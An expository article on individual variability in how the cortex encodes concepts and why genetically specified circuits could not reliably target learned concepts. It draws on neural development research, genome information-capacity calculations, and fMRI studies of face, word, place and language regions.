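# Individual variability in how the cortex encodes concepts, and why innate circuits cannot simply read it

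## Concepts, neural codes and innate circuits: the background

Much of human perception, memory and thought depends on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. People learn many of the same concepts, but the neurons that carry a given concept differ from one brain to the next. Some broad regions, such as those for faces, are nevertheless in similar places in most people. How much brains differ, and at what scale, bears on the old question of how far genes can build reactions to particular ideas directly into the brain.

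In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) considers a hypothetical circuit, built by genes, that makes a person afraid when they think about death. Turner says this circuit would have to fire whenever the person thinks about death and at no other time. It therefore needs an input that differs reliably between the two conditions. A corpse has a look and a smell, but people also think about death while reading a will, listening to a doctor, or lying awake in a dark room with nothing relevant to see or hear. All these occasions involve activity in the neurons that represent death in that particular person. So the circuit needs a connection to those neurons, and genes would have to supply the connection, or a rule for making it, without any information about what the person would later learn.

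The concept of a friend raises the same difficulty, with the added complication that no two people have quite the same friends. An essay in Asterisk magazine on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives another example, of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The shame draws on innate machinery, although the brain has no innate representation of "scientist" or "colleague".

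### The cortex and the structures beneath it

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre to other cells. It meets them at synapses, junctions where a spike in one cell makes the next more or less likely to fire. Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain rests on four brains. The available data support averages anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. About 16 billion neurons lie in the cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), but the number differs between brains. In each of three studies the review cites, the highest count was at least double the lowest.

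The cortex is a broad, thin sheet. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues measured one hemisphere from a 65-year-old woman and found that its cortex covered about 940 square centimetres and was mostly between 2 and 4 millimetres thick (*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, 2013). The cortex is also densely wired. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped about one cubic millimetre of a patient's temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, and counted 16,087 neurons and roughly 150 million synapses (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024). Each neuron receives thousands of connections, nearly all of them weak. Learning works largely by changing the strength of these connections, so two people with different histories can end up with different circuits in tissue that looks much alike.

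Many innate reactions run through structures deeper in the brain than the cortex. The hypothalamus, a small cluster of cell groups near the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and mating. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. Parts of the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure inside the temporal lobe, contribute to innate defensive reactions, although the amygdala is also heavily involved in learning. The earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex, so the common description of these deeper structures as "older" is only loosely accurate.

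According to Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, made up of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a mostly hardwired steering part, with the hypothalamus and brainstem at its core. In his account, the steering part supplies innate reactions and the reward signals that guide learning. It also has its own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, at the top of the brainstem, responds to simple cues for motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. In mice, a dark shape expanding in the upper visual field triggers flight through such a route. Other researchers have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company, as well as circuits that control mating. The details of Byrnes's theory are far from established, and the hardwired structures retain some capacity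 to change. Still, these examples show that innate circuits can be elaborate and can support social behavior as well as breathing and digestion.

### Addresses and pointers

A *concept* is a learned representation of a kind, an individual or a relation (a face, one's sister, being cheated) that the brain uses across many situations. Its *neural code* is the pattern of activity, in one neuron or many, that stands for it in a given brain. By a conservative estimate, a picture of a single object activates at least a million neurons in the parts of the cortex that process objects.

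Turner uses *neural address* to mean anything that identifies the neurons carrying a code. The obvious example is their position, but their connections or cell type can also serve as an address. Cell type can do so because a growing fibre can recognise its target by the molecules on the target's surface.

A *readout* is a circuit that takes the activity of other neurons as input and responds when a particular code is present. An *innate circuit* gets its wiring and function from genes and development, without learning the content it responds to. A *hardwired pointer* is an innate readout wired in advance to respond to the neural code for one particular learned concept.

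The imagined death circuit would be a hardwired pointer. The circuit that makes a mouse run from an expanding shadow is also innate, but it isn't a pointer in this sense because its input comes from the senses and involves no learned concept. Turner accepts that circuits of this second kind are possible. For example, he thinks genes could attach a detector for cute faces to the retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals out of the eye, because development puts those cells in predictable places.

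### Three claims about genes and concepts

Disputes about innate ideas often conflate three claims: that genes influence how a concept forms, that they influence where in the brain it forms, and that they specify a circuit that detects it.

Genes almost certainly influence how a person acquires the concept of death. They build the eyes and the brain's memory systems, they set how fast synapses change, and they may make some sights hold attention more than others. They also influence where concepts form, if only because they lay down the main routes by which signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex. But none of these influences provides an innate circuit that detects the concept. Turner compares this to machine learning. Programmers choose a network's training procedure and data, and so indirectly determine everything it learns, but they cannot say in advance which of its parts will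 represent trees.

The claims are especially easy to confuse when the evidence is about heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. The online essay *The heritability of human values* uses such evidence against Turner's view. But fear of death could be heritable even if nobody had a death detector. If genes make some people easier to frighten in general, those people may learn to dread funerals and hospitals sooner than others, and a twin study would then find that fear of death is heritable. Low heritability wouldn't rule out a death detector either, because a detector that was identical in everyone would add nothing to the differences between people that heritability measures.

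### Four scales

Whether a concept has a predictable location in the cortex depends on the scale. The coarsest scale is the *region*, a stretch of cortex about a centimetre across. Ribeiro and colleagues found about 20,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex at the front of the brain and over 90,000 in the primary visual cortex, at the back. A region of one square centimetre therefore holds roughly two to nine million neurons.

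A *voxel* is the small block of tissue that a brain scanner treats as a single point. In work on the cortex, it is typically a cube with sides of about 2 millimetres and a volume of 8 cubic millimetres. Ribeiro and colleagues measured densities from about 18,000 neurons per milligram in frontal and temporal cortex to 58,000 in the primary visual cortex. Since a cubic millimetre of brain weighs about a milligram, a voxel full of cortex contains roughly 140,000 to 460,000 neurons. The count by Shapson-Coe and colleagues gives slightly fewer for temporal cortex, about 130,000, along with more than a billion synapses. Some 70,000 voxels of this size would cover the whole cortex.

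Then there is the *single neuron*, whose cell body measures a few hundredths of a millimetre at most.

The last scale is not a matter of size. Neuroscientists often describe the activity of many neurons at once as a list of firing rates, one number for each neuron, and treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. A concept may then correspond to a *direction* in this space, even if no single neuron is devoted to it. A simple readout multiplies each firing rate by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold:

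w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Here the x's are the firing rates, θ is the threshold, and the w's are the strengths of the readout's synapses, which determine the direction.

A toy example with three neurons shows how a readout that works in one brain can fail in another. In Anna's brain, the thought of death produces the firing rates (9, 1, 4) and the thought of lunch produces (1, 9, 4). A readout with weights (1, −1, 0) and a threshold of zero gets 8 for death and −8 for lunch, so it fires only for death. In Ben's brain, the same rates occur in different neurons, so death produces (4, 9, 1) and lunch produces (4, 1, 9). The same readout now gets −5 for death and 3 for lunch, so it fires only for lunch. Ben's brain still contains the information, because the two thoughts are exactly as far apart as in Anna's, and a readout with different weights would separate them just as well.

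### What the instruments can see

Most of the evidence about people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a review of imaging in stroke, reports that the signal peaks some four to five seconds after the neural event and that blood flow could in principle reveal details as small as tenths of a millimetre. Most studies, though, use voxels several millimetres wide. The great advantage of fMRI is that it covers the entire brain of a healthy volunteer without surgery, so researchers can compare maps from hundreds of people.

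Logothetis (2012) argued in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that fMRI's limits come mostly from the brain and would remain with a better scanner. The signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. It follows the input to a patch of cortex and the processing within it more closely than the patch's output, and experimenters have recorded strong blood responses where there was no spiking. Where only a few neurons carry the relevant information, the signal may reveal little about them. The meaning of a rise or fall in the signal is also in some dispute. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that oxygen use moved the opposite way from the fMRI signal in about 40% of the voxels with significant changes. Noise probably accounts for much of that figure, since most of those voxels show no statistically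 reliable change in oxygen use in either direction. The mismatch is rare where the fMRI signal rises, but drops in the signal are harder to interpret.

*Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared fMRI with recordings from neurons in the same species. The researchers studied patches of cortex that respond to faces, using pattern analysis, which tries to work out what an animal saw from the pattern of activity over many voxels. They could readily decode the angle from which the monkey saw a face, but not whose face it was, although the neurons in those patches carried that information, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Discover magazine. They concluded that success depends heavily on how neurons with different preferences are arranged. If neurons with similar preferences are grouped together,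 a voxel responds more to some faces than to others, but if they are finely mixed, the voxel averages the difference away. A failure to find a code with fMRI is therefore weak evidence that the code is missing. It may be better evidence that the code is not organized by position at the scale of a voxel, and a hardwired pointer that relied on position at that scale would have the same problem as fMRI.

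Researchers have to put electrodes into the brain to record single neurons. According to Logothetis, an electrode registers the spikes of individual neurons at its tip and the pooled spiking of small populations within 100 to 300 micrometres. These recordings are direct evidence about neural codes, but the samples are tiny. For *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* (2026), researchers placed a bundle of fine wires in about one cubic millimetre of face-selective cortex in each of five macaques and isolated 157 neurons in all, between 13 and 44 per animal. The same volume of human temporal cortex contains about 16,000 neurons. Researchers also cannot match a neuron in one person with "the same" neuron in another, so comparisons between people at this scale have to be statistical.

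### A test for each scale

At every scale, we can ask whether a readout fixed before birth could find the same concept in a new person. "Fixed" refers to the rule for wiring the readout, since the circuit itself may mature years later. To succeed, the readout would have to respond to the concept and to nothing else, even in people whose lives have been very different.

A pointer to a region would need the same kind of content to be represented in the same part of the cortex in nearly everyone. Even then, it could not pick out a single concept, because a region's several million neurons help represent many things, and a readout that pooled them all could not tell a sister from a stranger. A voxel contains a few hundred thousand neurons, which is still too many to isolate a concept. A pointer to a single neuron would need that neuron to represent the same concept in every brain, or to carry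 a marker that genes could specify and that stayed matched to the concept through learning. A pointer to a direction in population activity would need a suitable set of weights, and in the toy case the weights that worked for Anna failed for Ben.

Neuroscientists face a practical version of this problem when they apply a model of one person's brain to another's. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026), researchers trained a model linking word meanings to activity across the cortex on one person's responses to five hours of stories. They then applied it to another person, using a converter between the two brains trained on responses to silent films. This method greatly reduces the scanning needed, but it still requires recordings from the new person's brain after that person has learned the concepts, and no such recordings are available to guide the wiring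 that genes specify.

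## What genes can specify when they wire a brain

Genes wire a brain indirectly, since DNA contains no plan of the finished circuit. Nearly every cell in the body has the same 20,000 or so genes. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* explains that cells become different by switching on different combinations of these genes, partly in response to signals from their surroundings. In a young neuron, the combination determines which proteins appear on the cell's surface, and those proteins affect where its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes, will grow and which cells it will form synapses with. The precision of the wiring therefore depends on how finely these signals and proteins distinguish one neuron from another.

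### Dividing the cortex into areas

The cortex begins as a sheet of dividing cells with no visible areas. A protein called FGF8 diffuses backwards from a small source near the front, and its concentration falls with distance. The concentration affects several transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action*, FGF8 raises the level of one factor, SP8, and lowers the levels of two others, EMX2 and COUP-TFI, that promote the character of the rear cortex. Another transcription factor, PAX6, forms a gradient opposite to EMX2's.

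Altering the gradients moves the areas. *Regulation of Area Identity in the Mammalian Neocortex by Emx2 and Pax6* (2000) reported that the front areas expand and the rear areas contract in mice without working EMX2, and that the reverse happens in mice without PAX6. Removing COUP-TFI from the cortex greatly enlarges the main motor area and shrinks the touch area. Adding a source of FGF8 at the rear of the embryonic mouse cortex can produce a second touch area and a second visual area, and the extra visual area responds to visual stimuli. There is less evidence in humans. *FGF8-mediated gene regulation affects regional identity in human cerebral organoids* studied small pieces of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. In these organoids, FGF8 increased the activity of some genes typical of front areas and decreased the activity of some typical of rear areas, but had only a limited effect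 on overall area identity.

These gradients specify only roughly where an axon should go. *Fgf8 regulates the development of intra-neocortical projections* found that in newborn mice, axons from neurons at the front of the cortex stay within a large front domain, and those from the rear stay within a large rear domain. The pattern was the same in mutants whose cortex received no input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin. So genes can keep a cortical axon in the front or the rear without sensory input, but that leaves billions of possible targets.

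Sharper borders seem to need more than a gradient. Biologists have long argued over whether the dividing cells already carry a map of the future areas (the protomap hypothesis) or whether the cortex starts out uniform and fibres from the thalamus impose the areas later (the protocortex hypothesis). *Development and Arealization of the Cerebral Cortex* (Cadwell, Bhaduri and colleagues, 2019) proposes a combination in which genes set up broad "proto-regions" and neural activity then sharpens the borders.

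Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, found signs of both processes in the human fetus. They measured gene activity in more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the cortex. Most areas differed only gradually from front to back, but an abrupt border separated the primary visual cortex from the area beside it. This border was missing at 18 weeks of pregnancy and present at 20, when it appeared only among neurons that had finished migrating and not among the dividing cells that produce them. This would fit with an influence from thalamic fibres, though the study did not test that directly.

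### Guiding fibres and keeping maps in order

Within an area, neurons often form a map. For example, neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the visual parts of the brain. Surface proteins called ephrins help lay out these maps. In mice, axons from the temple side of the retina carry many receptors for one group of ephrins, and axons from the nose side carry few. These ephrins repel axons that carry the receptors, and their level rises from the front of the superior colliculus to the back, so axons from the temple side stop near the front while the others grow on towards the back. Two gradients can therefore order thousands of axons along an axis without a separate label for each one. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that molecular gradients of this kind also set the axes of the maps for touch, hearing, smell and movement, and that changing the expression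 of the genes involved distorts the maps.

The resulting address is a rough map position, which spontaneous activity refines. Before the eyes open, waves of spikes sweep across the retina, so neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time and distant ones do not. Synapses that are active together on the same target tend to grow stronger and those active out of step tend to weaken, so each target neuron ends up with input from a small patch of retina.

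This method can make the map more precise than molecular gradients alone can. But it works because neighbouring cells in any retina will later see neighbouring parts of the world, so a wave generated in complete darkness already contains the information the map needs. A fetus cannot generate a comparable signal for the face of a friend it has not met. A position on the map also indicates only a place in the visual field, not which object is there, such as a friend, a dog or a lamp.

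### Labels that work without position

A cell's type can also serve as its address, and a study of the smell system in mice shows how well this can work when position is no guide. The piriform cortex receives signals from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, and sends fibres back to the bulb and to other structures. Diodato, Ruinart de Brimont and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular signatures of neural connectivity in the olfactory cortex*, injected a tracer into several of these targets. The tracer travelled back along the fibres to the cell bodies, where the researchers checked which genes were active. Of the cells that sent fibres to the bulb, 80% contained the protein Cux1 and none contained the protein Reelin. Of those that sent fibres to part of the amygdala, 83% contained Reelin, and they lacked Cux1.

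In normal mice the two groups lie in different layers, so position might explain the match. The researchers therefore studied reeler mice, which cannot make Reelin and have jumbled cortical layers. In these mice the two groups were intermixed throughout the depth of the piriform cortex, yet 87% of the cells projecting to the bulb still contained Cux1. For the cells projecting to the amygdala, the researchers instead used the gene Fezf2, which normally accompanies Reelin, and found it active in 84% of them. Neither group had the other's marker. The markers therefore predict where a cell projects, but this does not show that the marker genes steer the axons. Even so, the connections still matched the cells' molecular identity when the cells were in the wrong places.

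Such a label identifies a type of cell. Fibres from the olfactory bulb spread diffusely over the piriform cortex, and neither Cux1 nor Fezf2 indicates which odours a cell has come to respond to. Labels in the nose are more informative. Each sensory neuron there uses one of about 1,000 receptor genes, and neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same fixed spots in the bulb. The receptor also determines what the neuron detects, so the label indicates this from the start. A cortical neuron acquires its role in a learned concept through experience, and its cell type does not reveal that role.

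There are also few labels relative to the number of neurons. Qian and colleagues sorted the cells of the fetal cortex into 114 subtypes, 58 of them excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire. If the cortex's 16 billion neurons were spread evenly over these subtypes, each label would cover about 140 million neurons. The true number of types may well be higher, because the researchers used only 300 genes to sort the cells, and the number of excitatory groups they could distinguish within a single age rose from 16 at week 15 to 62 at week 34. Combining a cell's type with its area and layer would further reduce the number of neurons per label. But even with 100,000 labels, each would cover 160,000 neurons, about as many as in a voxel.

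### Counting the connections

Genes could wire a small enough brain without general rules. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every member of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of the connections between its neurons would take at most 90,000 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

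The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Identifying one neuron among 16 billion takes 34 bits, because 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. A list that went through the neurons in order and identified the target of every synapse would therefore need:

10¹⁴ synapses × 34 bits ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

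That is roughly half a million times what the genome can hold.

The counts behind this figure are uncertain, but the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. The cubic millimetre that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped had about 9,300 synapses per neuron, which would give 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for 16 billion neurons. Scaling that sample up to the volume of the whole cortex gives about 0.8 × 10¹⁴. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports counts of cortical neurons from 7.2 to 32 billion. At 9,300 synapses per neuron, the list would be about 350,000 times too long for the lowest count and 1.7 million times too long for the highest. Even if every synapse reached only one of the nearest million neurons, so that each address needed only 20 bits, the list would still be over 300,000 times too long.

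Zador does the calculation for the whole brain, using 10¹¹ neurons and 37 bits per synapse, and describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small. The paper's figures give a factor of about 600,000, slightly under six orders of magnitude.

### Compressed wiring rules

The calculation rules out an explicit list of connections, but short rules can specify very large networks. A grid of any size needs only the rule that each neuron connect to its four nearest neighbours. Zador calls the compression of innate abilities into a small genome the *genomic bottleneck*, and argues that much animal behaviour is encoded this way. Closely related species of deer mice, for instance, dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

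Such rules can leave unspecified what neurons will represent. When young rats first explore outside the nest, hippocampal neurons called place cells already form a map of the surroundings, so the tendency to form such a map seems to be innate. The places these cells respond to depend on the environment, and new responses form whenever the rat enters a new one.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compressed rules could produce a working skill in artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. They partly trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained much smaller "genomic" networks to reproduce its weights. A genomic network took the binary labels of two units in the large network and output the weight of the connection between them. They then restarted the large network with the generated weights,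 trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

Genomic networks with 1,973 parameters could encode the large network's 636,010, a 322-fold compression. With the generated weights, the large network recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% by chance. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy to chance, so accuracy depended on their arrangement. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. In one video game, performance stayed near the trained level up to about 3,500-fold compression.

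These ratios are well below the half a million the cortex would require. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks allow more compression, because the length of the labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. The compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster, and their innate skills were fairly specific. A start derived from digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing pictures. In the photograph network, the first layers gave a useful start on a different task, reading house numbers, but the last two made learning slower than a random start.

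Giving every unit its own label is also a large departure from biology. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a more realistic approach by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), who let simulated evolution adjust only the connection probabilities between cell types. The resulting networks of spiking neurons had some innate ability to compute and control movement.

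The simulations make it plausible that a small genome can build elaborate innate skills, but they provide much less support for the idea that it can build pointers to learned concepts. In the digit network, the labels of the input units encoded fixed positions in the image, and each output unit stood for the same digit in every generation. The units in between could also keep their roles, because each generation started from weights that reflected the previous one's training. Children do not inherit the synapses that hold their parents' concepts, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that passing on the results of training resembles Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired traits, and is biologically unrealistic.

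### The cost of a single pointer

The genome has room to store a hardwired pointer to a single cortical neuron, since the 34 bits that identify the neuron would fit into 17 base pairs. By a conservative estimate, a picture of one object activates a million neurons. Even a list of all of them would take only 34 million bits, or about half of 1% of the genome.

This assumes that every neuron has its own number that a growing axon could recognise. The known cell-type labels are far less specific than that. Even if every neuron had such a number, one that works in a mother's brain could be useless in her daughter's, as Anna's readout was in Ben's. Natural selection could favour a particular number only if it led to the same concept in most of the people who inherited it.

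## Where face, place, word and language regions lie in different people

In most people, a handful of patches on the underside and outer side of the brain each respond more to one category, such as faces, places, bodies or words, than to other things. Neuroscientists call these patches *category-selective regions*, and they call the layout of functions on one person's cortex that person's *functional topography*. A region is far larger than a single neuron, so a circuit that only had to reach a region could use a rough position, which molecular gradients can supply. Whether that would work depends on how closely the regions line up from one person to the next.

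### Finding a region in one person

Researchers find these regions with a *localizer*, a short scan during which a volunteer looks at pictures grouped by category. *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used 25-second blocks, each showing ten pictures of faces, places, tools or body parts while the volunteer did a memory task. Software estimates how strongly each voxel responds to each category and tests whether it responds more to faces than to the other categories on average. The researchers mark the voxels that pass a statistical threshold and outline the patch on a model of that person's folded cortex.

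The outline changes somewhat from scan to scan. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, ran a localizer for words and objects twice in each of 45 volunteers. They compared the two results with a ratio now usually called the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both patches) ÷ (voxels in the first patch + voxels in the second)

Two patches of 100 voxels that share 50 voxels have an overlap score of 0.5. The overlap between the two runs was about 0.6 with a lenient threshold but only about 0.2 with the strictest, at which 8 of the 45 volunteers had no detectable word region and 18 had no detectable object region. The scanner was weak by current standards, but in any such study, some of the apparent difference between two people is measurement noise.

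Averaging many people's scans reduces noise but can hide regions whose location varies from person to person. Researchers first stretch each brain to fit a common template, then average the responses at each point. Suppose one point on the template falls in Anna's word region and in Ben's face region. If the response to words is two units stronger than the response to faces in Anna and two units weaker in Ben, the average difference is zero, and the point seems to respond equally to both.

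In *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found a word region in 70 of 82 children and 13 of 14 adults. When they averaged the same scans on a template, no part of the underside of the left hemisphere preferred text, although areas that preferred faces, objects and limbs were still visible.

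The method used to stretch brains into alignment also makes a large difference. Older methods match brains as three-dimensional volumes, while newer ones unfold the cortex and match it as a surface. According to *The impact of traditional neuroimaging methods on the spatial localization* (2018), the most common volume-based approach locates cortical areas only 35% as well as the best surface-based one. Poor alignment can therefore make people's brains look more different than they are.

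### Two face regions, usually

The best-known category-selective region is the fusiform face area. It lies on the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the underside of the brain, and most researchers have treated it as a single region. Chen and colleagues examined it in 1,053 adults aged 22 to 37. One researcher outlined the face-selective patches in each hemisphere by hand, a second checked the outlines, and a third, an anatomist, decided the final version. They identified 4,116 regions in 2,106 hemispheres.

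Every hemisphere had at least one identifiable face region on the fusiform gyrus, and 95.4% had two, one further forward than the other. A gap averaging 0.59 centimetres separated the two regions in 68.8% of hemispheres, and they touched in 26.7%. The points that responded most selectively to faces in each region were 2.27 centimetres apart on average, measured along the surface of the cortex.

Chen and colleagues found that the cortex in the gap between the two face regions responded most to bodies in about 28 people who had returned for a second scan. A readout aimed halfway between the face regions would therefore often land on cortex that responds most to bodies.

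The percentages may understate how uniform the layout is. The two regions differed in cortical thickness, connections and the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, and these differences were similar whether or not the regions touched. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that most of the touching pairs have a gap too narrow for the scanner to resolve. The two regions also seem to contribute differently to perception. In earlier work they cite, electrical stimulation of the front region made it hard to name faces, while stimulation of the back region distorted how faces looked. The pattern of face responses was more alike in identical than in fraternal twins, which suggests some genetic influence.

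The 95.4% figure, however, depends on a lenient threshold. Chen and colleagues chose it because a strict one would have shrunk the patches and exaggerated the number of gaps. *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* (Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter threshold in 19 people and identified the back region in 32 of 38 hemispheres and the front region in 28. Two regions per hemisphere is still the usual pattern, but the number of exceptions varies with the method.

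The folds of the brain help locate the regions. A groove called the mid-fusiform sulcus runs along the fusiform gyrus. The front face region lies beside the groove's front tip, and the back face region lies near its rear end and extends sideways into the next groove. The length of the mid-fusiform sulcus ranges from under 3 millimetres in some people to 7 centimetres in others. Chen and colleagues also used this groove to label the regions, so their counts are not an independent test of how well it predicts a region's position.

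### A smaller and less predictable word region

The visual word form area responds more to text than to other images. It usually lies in the left hemisphere, in or near the occipitotemporal sulcus, the groove on the outer side of the fusiform gyrus. It develops as a person learns to read, so it is an example of a region whose content evolution could not have set in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues scanned children aged 7 to 13 and adults aged 21 to 34 while they looked at text, invented letters, faces, objects and limbs. The volunteers watched for repeated images in half of the runs, and in the rest they ignored the images and watched for a dot to change colour. Within a person, the word regions found with the two tasks overlapped with an average Dice coefficient of 0.465, and the overlap was greater in adults than in children. A region defined using one task also responded most to text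 during the other, so the scans were detecting a real and fairly stable region in each person.

There was much less agreement between people. Mitchell and colleagues transferred everyone's regions to a template and looked for the point that the most people shared. For words, that point fell within the region of 67.1% of the adults and 25.7% of the children, compared with 78.6% and 46.2% for faces.

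When people's regions for the same category didn't line up, they often overlapped someone else's region for a different category. About two thirds of the template points that belonged to at least one adult's word region also belonged to another adult's face region. Among children, the share was higher, at over four fifths, partly because there were more children and each added person can only extend the shared area.

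Duncan and colleagues found that each person's point of strongest response to words lay on average 15 millimetres from the group's peak, compared with 9 millimetres for objects. The word peak was in the occipitotemporal sulcus in 20 of the 45 volunteers, on the crest of the fusiform gyrus in 18, and on the next ridge out in 7. Noise contributes to this scatter, because the word peaks from two runs in the same person were 7.4 millimetres apart. But if the noise in the two runs was independent, it would account for only a small part of the 15 millimetres.

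A bigger reservation about these peaks is that they may not mark the patch that responds more to text than to anything else. Duncan and colleagues compared words with a blank screen, because comparing words with strings of consonants did not give reliable results in individuals. Their word peak is therefore the place that responds most when someone reads, and pictures of objects activated the same area just as strongly.

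Higher-resolution scans show more structure. For *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* (2024), Pillet, Cerrahoğlu and colleagues scanned 19 people at 7 tesla with 1.8-millimetre voxels, and analysed each brain in its own shape, without smoothing the data. In the left hemisphere, 16 of the 19 had three separate clusters that preferred words, arranged from back to front among areas for faces, hands and bodies. In 13 people, another patch that preferred words or other characters adjoined the rear face region or split it in two.

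Pillet and colleagues found no fold that clearly predicted where the word clusters were, but the areas that preferred hands were a better guide. The middle word cluster usually lay between the first and second hand areas, counting from the back, and the front word cluster lay just ahead of the second. This pattern did not hold in the right hemisphere, where word responses were weaker and only three people had the front cluster. Pillet and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions about which patches to group were subjective.

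The order of neighbouring regions can be more consistent across people than their coordinates. This helps a researcher who can see the hand areas on a scan, but a growing nerve fibre could use that order only if the hand areas carried a molecular marker it could detect.

### Places

The parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, is easier to find. It lies on the collateral sulcus, a deep groove towards the midline of the brain. Rosenke and colleagues identified it in every right hemisphere and all but one left hemisphere of their 19 volunteers. After surface alignment, the positions of its centre and that of an early visual area were highly consistent across people, while the front face region varied more.

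*Preferential signal pathways during the perception and imagery of familiar scenes* mapped scene regions in 44 people and consistently found that the place area divided into a front and a back part. Remembering a place also activates somewhat different cortex from seeing one. In *A network linking scene perception and spatial memory systems*, activity for remembered places lay immediately in front of activity for visible scenes on each brain surface examined, and the two overlapped on the underside. A readout meant to respond to the thought of a place, and not just the sight of one, would therefore need a slightly different target.

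### Language

The language network covers much larger areas of the frontal and temporal lobes. Its localizer compares brain responses when people read sentences and when they read lists of pronounceable nonsense words. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so the difference mostly reflects how the brain processes words, grammar and meaning. The same areas respond when people listen to speech.

Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, combined such scans from 806 adults. In each person they selected the 10% of voxels across the whole brain with the strongest preference for language. They then counted how many people shared each location, which gave a *probabilistic atlas*, a map of the chance that a given point belongs to the language network. With volume alignment, the most widely shared location in the left hemisphere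 was among the selected voxels in 82% of people, and the one in the right hemisphere in 64%. Surface alignment raised these figures to 90% and 80%.

These figures are high partly because the target, a tenth of the brain, is large. A stricter definition gives a much smaller network. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied 772 people and counted only voxels with a statistically significant preference for sentences. On average, a person's language areas occupied 22.1 cubic centimetres, about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter. The five main areas on the left accounted for 15.2 cubic centimetres, and their counterparts on the right for 3.6.

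A few per cent of right-handers, and a larger minority of left-handers, rely mainly on the right hemisphere for language, so a readout aimed at the left would reach the wrong side of their brains. The atlas by Lipkin and colleagues probably includes few such people, because 93% of the participants with recorded handedness were right-handed.

Some parts of the language network appear more consistently across people than others. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* used scans to map the network separately in each person. In one group of five volunteers, all five had the main frontal and temporal regions, but several smaller regions appeared in only three or four. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* maps many brain networks in more than 9,900 people. The networks' general location is similar across individuals,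 but their exact shape and extent vary greatly.

### Aiming at the average location

Suppose genes could send a fibre to the point on the template that most often belongs to a given region. The overlap maps show how often the fibre would land in that region.

| Target | People | Share whose region includes the best point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word region, left | 82 children | 25.7% | Mitchell and colleagues |
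| Word region, left | 14 adults | 67.1% | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Face regions, left | 82 children | 46.2% | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Face regions, left | 14 adults | 78.6% | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Language network, left (volume alignment) | 806 adults | 82% | Lipkin and colleagues |
| Language network, left (surface alignment) | 804 adults | 90% | Lipkin and colleagues |

The rows are only loosely comparable because the definitions of the regions differ. The figures are also slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose and scored each best point using the same people. Even with this bias, a fibre aimed at the best point for faces would miss in about one adult in five.

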